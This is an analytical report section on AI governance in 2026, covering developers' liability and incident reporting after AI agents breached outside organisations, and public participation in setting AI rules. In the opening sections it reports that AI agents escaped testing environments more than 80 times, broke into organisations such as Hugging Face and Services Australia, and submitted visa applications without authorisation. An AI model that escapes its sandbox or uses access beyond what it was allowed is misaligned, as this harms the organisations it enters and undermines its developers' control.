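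Khan points out that the law against unfair practices can apply when a business injures others by failing to take adequate precautions. Unfairness fits these breaches better than deception, since OpenAI had not misled Hugging Face. But unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers, which is harder to show when the direct victim is a company or a foreign government. Here too, an order would probably come well before any money.

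Several American states have acted as well, mostly on behalf of people who use ChatGPT. The attorney general of Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and violated laws protecting consumers and children. Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of concealing safety risks, and New York leads a group of states investigating how the company treats consumer data and minors, according to the newsletter CareChronicle. California's November suit, over at least 80 escapes from testing environments, is the most relevant to the Hugging Face attack. It seeks safeguards to prevent future harm, which would not compensate past victims.

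### Who is responsible

Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, holds developers responsible even when their agents act independently. Speaking on 17 October about AI systems that hack websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). He was speaking partly about Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, repair their systems and prevent it from happening again.

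Clayton and Khan agree on this point despite having little else in common politically, which lends it some credibility. It is hard to dispute as a moral principle, since OpenAI and Anthropic chose to run the tests, controlled the safeguards and stood to gain from the results. The Force is also to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, which suggests that Clayton's colleagues still consider the legal question open.

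The visa case shows how much a victim's options depend on who it is. The American government had switched off two of Anthropic's models in June, so it could tell the company what to do and expect obedience. Hugging Face could rely on its own experts and on the publicity that an attack on it would attract. Most of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified have none of these advantages.

Suppose each of 100 organisations spends $30,000 checking and repairing its systems after a breach. The total loss is $3 million, which a developer ought to consider when it decides how securely to run its tests. But to recover its $30,000, each victim would have to hire lawyers and technical experts, whose fees could easily be ten times that. A joint lawsuit would spread the cost, but the agents entered each system differently and did different things there, so the victims might struggle to prove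 their cases together. So none of them would have a good reason to sue, and the developer would pay nothing.

Existing law therefore seems to make developers answerable mainly to victims with a large loss and good evidence. Khan could fairly reply that this is true of much corporate wrongdoing and is why public enforcers exist, but redress then depends on whether an official decides to act and whether that official has any duty to the victim. Officials elected in California, for example, do not depend on Services Australia for votes.

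### Plans for reporting incidents

Victims can't use any of these routes until they know something has happened to them. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", Stan reports, and Clayton said it was considering compulsory reporting. But the reporting system that Emil Michael is to build was not backed by any law, and the 3 December timetable does not cover reporting.

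Australia has announced more but enacted nothing yet. Its review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report AI incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese plans national standards by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027. A new regulator could penalise companies that do not rapidly notify the government, and the AI Safety Institute would assess models independently.

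The review also proposed looking at protections for developers that report incidents and near misses promptly. Without protection, a company has a reason not to search its records thoroughly, because it may be held responsible for each breach it finds. The protection should limit what a regulator may do with a report, but the victim should still be able to use the same facts in court.

The American state laws set deadlines for reports to state officials, and Australia's plan also focuses on telling the government. Neither guarantees that anyone will tell a private victim. A better rule would require the developer to tell the affected organisation directly, through its official security contact, even if the investigation is unfinished. OpenAI says it now does this voluntarily. If a 72-hour limit had applied from the day OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach, Services Australia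 would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before the team recorded the breach, when nobody had yet looked.

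## Public participation in setting AI rules

The organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into had no say in how the company tested its models. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public to help write rules for AI, and in November 2026 Americans elected a new Congress after a campaign in which AI was a major issue. How much power this gives people depends on what happens to their answers. A company can ask people for their opinions, but it hears them only if it must take those opinions into account. People decide only if the result binds the company whether or not it agrees.

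### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give ordinary people. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on involving residents in its programmes, and she took her examples from urban renewal and anti-poverty schemes. The table applies her rungs to Calder, the fictional developer whose model somebody used to close a foreign port.

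| Rung | What it might look like at Calder |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Port operators and other outsiders run the body that decides on releases |
| 7. Delegated power | They hold most of the seats on that body |
| 6. Partnership | Calder has to negotiate the terms of a release with them |
| 5. Placation | They get two seats on a committee that advises Calder |
| 4. Consultation | Calder surveys them before the release |
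| 3. Informing | Calder publishes its safety framework |
| 2. Therapy | Calder answers their complaints with a course on using AI |
| 1. Manipulation | Calder appoints a panel of them and coaches it to support the release |

Arnstein ranks public participation on a ladder of eight rungs. She calls the lowest two non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. People on the consultation rung can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. She warns that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge claim to have considered every side, while only some sides benefit.

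Whoever picks the questions put to the public also has power. At a meeting in New Haven, officials told 300 residents that they were taking part in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood, since hardly anyone would object.

The ladder measures power, not the quality of decisions, so the top rung isn't always the best. If port operators controlled every release, they might block models that would help millions of other people, because the ports would bear much of the risk and get little of the benefit.

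### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers against these principles and learns to prefer those that fit them better. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues tested whether the public could write such a list. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

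The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race, which the survey company did not track well enough. They left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, starting with 21 that the researchers supplied. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

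The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered off topic, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other agreed, for example, the score was 0.765. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the larger group but only half of the smaller one scored 0.475, even though nearly four fifths of all participants agreed with it.

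The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and wrote more about what a model should do than about what it shouldn't. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer a factual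 question that some people dispute. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, and the other model refused to answer.

The experiment shows that a company can use public votes to train a working model with little loss of performance. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for any particular principle. The constitution also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and resolving them is often the hardest part of writing a rule.

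*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, because a statement needed support in both groups. But it protects only minorities large and distinct enough for the software to detect. A small religious community whose members voted with the larger group on most subjects could still be outvoted on the subject it cared about most.

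Researchers chose the question, which was how a chatbot should behave. They discarded the statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a change to the constitution could not give the model that ability. Participants therefore could not raise what a company should do when its model discovers a crime. The result was not binding, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on accessibility, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants had nearly full control over an experimental model but were only consulted on the product that people used.

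### OpenAI's requests for public input

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It chose the recipients and announced from the start that the results would not bind it, so the participants had no power over the company.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge examples of model behaviour. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining the ranking. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

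The participants agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and another AI model turned these differences into proposed amendments, which the company reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec.

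This too was consultation. OpenAI selected the prompts and did not ask participants afterwards whether the proposed amendments reflected what they had meant. The company acknowledged both limits, and also that people had judged each answer in isolation, without weighing, for instance, a more permissive rule on erotica against children's safety. The 80 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of consent to the Model Spec as a whole, which participants had not been asked to read.

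OpenAI has since written in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment to help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI. That is a large claim for a process that has so far dealt with how a chatbot answers questions. Neither company has asked the public when to release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, or how much evidence of safety to require first. The drafters of the European code of practice consulted outsiders about such matters, though developers had better access to the drafters than others did.

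A citizens' assembly might deal with harder questions because its members would have time to weigh one aim against another, which OpenAI's participants lacked. Members are usually chosen by lottery and spend days hearing from experts and debating one another before making recommendations. No government is known to have let such an assembly make a binding decision on frontier AI.

### What the 2026 polls asked

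Opinion polls reach more people than these experiments, but they ask much simpler questions. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over the four days to 20 September 2026. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, published in The Straits Times, reports the results using Reuters' paraphrase of the questions. It says 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, 55 per cent said good and 13 per cent said bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. Given a choice, 73 per cent preferred developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world.

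These results show a clear preference for caution, well outside the 3-point margin of error, but they don't show who respondents think should slow AI down or by how much. Someone who approved could have had in mind an agreement among companies, a federal law or a treaty. The question about staying ahead also made people choose between two aims that many politicians say they can combine. The poll came days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, and 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown.

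Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. If the poll combined AI development and data centres in one question, as this summary does, people who objected only to data centres could have said yes. The pause was also more popular than regulation, which is odd because a compulsory pause would be a very strict form of regulation. The mention of safeguards may have made the pause sound more reasonable, or some people may have imagined a voluntary one.

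The same article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question is better because it mentions a drawback. But "independent" could describe an auditor the developer hires, as in the White House accord, or a federal agency that can block a release.

Many Americans are also suspicious of the companies' own proposals. In June, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about regulations that AI companies had proposed. Its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), found that 43 per cent thought the proposals were "primarily designed to benefit the companies" and 9 per cent thought they were primarily meant to protect the public. About 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and a third didn't know enough to say. Polls that don't offer a "don't know" option may therefore overstate how many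 people have a view.

People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust government. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that in January, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 51 per cent wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, and 54 per cent said the same of the technology industry. The three-point gap is too small to mean much, but the answers fit shared authority at least as well as sole federal control.

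CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation. The poll is evidence against the claim that voters want AI left alone, but not evidence of support for annual audits, a 72-hour reporting deadline or a government veto over releases, because the pollsters did not ask about them.

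### The November vote and the data centres

Unlike a poll, an election is binding. On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They also took six governorships from Republicans, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice of candidates, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

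Lau and colleagues seem right to think that voters gave Congress a mandate to act on AI, but that its shape is unclear. The exit poll combined AI and data centers, and a voter who called them a major factor might have wanted strict testing of models, lower electricity bills or more construction jobs. Voters also had to choose between candidates with positions on many other subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that few Americans in an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC thought either party was better at handling AI. People who see little difference between the parties on AI can't do much to steer AI policy by voting for one of them.

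The winners support a range of federal bills, from incident reporting to a ban on superintelligence, but President Trump can veto any of them. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Electing a representative is hard to place on Arnstein's ladder because it gives citizens real power over who decides but little over any particular rule.

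Voters had much more direct power over data centres. They passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring. Measures that become law bind developers, which puts them near the top of the ladder of participation. They are the clearest case in 2026 of ordinary people making decisions that AI companies have to obey.

However, they decided only where companies may build and on what terms. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October found that about two thirds of Americans opposed new data centres and even more opposed building them in their own communities, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Noise, water and electricity bills could explain much of this opposition, so the measures are poor evidence of what people think about safety tests. A developer can often build in another county, though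 the measures might slow the training of new models if enough places passed them. That would be a crude way to control AI, because it would delay a careful developer as much as a reckless one.

It is still reasonable for people to use the power they have. A resident of Ohio may be able to vote on a data center that runs OpenAI's models, even though she can't vote on whether the company releases them.

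### Countries without a leading developer

Most people in the world have neither kind of vote. Their governments have to persuade companies and officials in the United States or China, or restrict what those companies may sell in their countries. Australia's parliament could question OpenAI about the Medicare breach, but only after it had happened.

Finland and Norway have tried to organise such countries in advance. By around the start of October 2026, 28 countries had endorsed their "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, an opinion column in The Indian Express by a lawyer and digital rights researcher. Under the call, companies would have to test their models before deployment and submit them to independent evaluation. Countries would adopt common standards for reporting incidents and set up an institution to write standards and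 verify that companies meet them.

If companies and governments agreed to all this, the signatories would gain some power to write rules, see evidence and check compliance. But as the column describes the call, the signatories do not ask for a power to stop a model or for compensation when one causes harm, so the port operator would learn more about its attacker but would still have to pay for the nine days.

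Neither the United States nor China joined. The American government has rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", at the United Nations or elsewhere. 28 countries can still require tests of models sold within their own borders, as the European Union already does, but an international inspector would probably need American companies' consent to look inside their models. The American refusal doesn't clearly conflict with public opinion there. In the May Fox News poll, 51 per cent wanted the country to coordinate with others on AI, including six in ten Democrats, while 49 per cent wanted it to act independently, including six in ten Republicans.

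China offers a different forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which it launched in July with 29 founding members. The organisation is based in Shanghai and open to any country. It is meant to help match AI supply with demand, set standards and bring national rules closer together. Countries that mainly want affordable models may prefer it to the Finnish and Norwegian plan. Members will have a formal seat, but China leads the organisation, which has no authority over the leading American developers. China says it respects the UN's role as the main channel for governing AI, but it remains wary of agendas it considers centred on the West.

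The Indian Express column argues that India should support the Finnish and Norwegian call. India does not build the leading models but uses them widely, so it has a direct interest in their safety. The same reasoning applies to dozens of other countries, and it is stronger than an appeal to global solidarity because it doesn't depend on generosity.

These plans would spread authority among more states, which could be a large improvement, but someone would still have to consult the people who live in them, because including a government doesn't guarantee its public a say. A minister can sign an international call without asking anyone at home, and some governments that could join either group don't hold free elections.

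### Whether the subject is too technical

A common argument against public decisions on frontier AI is that few people understand the subject well enough. There is some evidence for this. Huang and colleagues had to screen out people who knew nothing about generative AI to get usable answers, even though they asked about how chatbots should behave rather than about technical subjects such as zero-day exploits. Arnstein had the same doubt about surveys. Poor mothers told interviewers that they most wanted playgrounds, but most didn't know what else they could ask for. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

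The usual reply is that how much risk to accept is a value judgement, and engineers have no special authority on those. Altman gave a good example in an interview, when explaining how his company's approach to strict safeguards differed from Anthropic's. He said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that most people would not make it.

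Altman's position isn't unreasonable in itself. Societies accept deaths on the road because people want to drive, and a developer that refused every risky request would also refuse many useful ones. The polls don't prove that Americans reject his trade, because none described a particular benefit and a particular harm. But his remark contains at least two claims. One is about how many bad things will happen and how large the benefits will be, which are factual matters that OpenAI's staff know a great deal about. Another is that the world should accept the exchange, which also depends on who gets the benefits and who suffers the harm.

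Suppose Calder's model would save its users $2 billion a year and cause $300 million a year in damage to organisations like the port. Calder's engineers are well placed to estimate both figures. The savings exceed the damage, but it doesn't follow that port operators should pay $300 million so that other people can save $2 billion. A public that understood the figures might allow the release on condition that Calder compensates the victims. Knowing about machine learning wouldn't help anyone decide whether that condition is fair. The users chose to take part, so Altman's point about agency applies to them but not to the port.

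Facts and values are harder to separate when the facts are uncertain. The Straits Times reported that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Other well-informed people think such fears are absurd. A vote can't establish who is right, and deferring to experts doesn't settle how cautious to be while they disagree. That is a judgement about how to treat uncertainty, and the people who would die if the pessimists were right have a strong claim to take part in it.

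People affected by a decision may also know things the experts don't. Planners in Denver thought poor residents needed shopping lessons because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that those stores also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the two sides agreed on a plan for new credit institutions. A port operator likewise knows better than any AI company what a nine-day closure does to a town's food supply.

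The public seems to want experts involved, provided they don't work for AI companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans' top choices to decide on the development of the most advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. AI companies came fourth. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so the survey's wording deserves some suspicion, but the answers don't suggest that people want to settle technical questions by popular vote.

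The argument that experts should decide is therefore convincing for test methods but weak for the limits those tests are meant to enforce, a distinction the British MPs also made. Voters don't need to know how to attack a hardened browser to decide whether a company needs outside permission before releasing a model that can. Juries make comparable decisions about surgery and engineering after hearing from specialists on both sides.

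Democratic consent also has limits, because American voters could approve a risk that falls mainly on foreigners or reject a model that would have helped find a cure for a disease they don't have. A majority's approval would be a better source of authority for the decision than Altman's judgement, but the port operator would still be right to complain.

### Legitimacy without power

Consultation can also strengthen the people who already decide. OpenAI writes that a key goal of its survey work is to increase the legitimacy of the way it shapes its models. That is a reasonable goal, and OpenAI also admits that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy. But a company that has surveyed 1,000 people can describe its rules as the product of public input even where it rejected what those people wanted, which is the danger Arnstein saw in New Haven.

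Companies still have reason to consult the public, since the public's constitution produced a less biased model and some of OpenAI's participants changed the Model Spec. The worry becomes serious if a company or government offers consultation in place of outside control. According to Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say it is modelled on the private regulator of American stockbrokers, but that regulator answers to a federal agency, while the new body would answer to nobody outside the industry. If it invited comments on its draft standards, the public would be on the fourth rung, and no elected official would have the authority to correct the result.

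A company could give consultation more force by stating in advance what it will do with the answers. Anthropic could have promised to train Claude on every statement that scored above 0.723, or to publish its reasons for leaving one out and let the participants reply. Letting participants choose some of the questions would also help, since a company may not want to ask the most important ones. But Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training, and it could withdraw a promise to the 1,002 participants just as easily. Participants would need a contract or a law to hold a company to such a promise.
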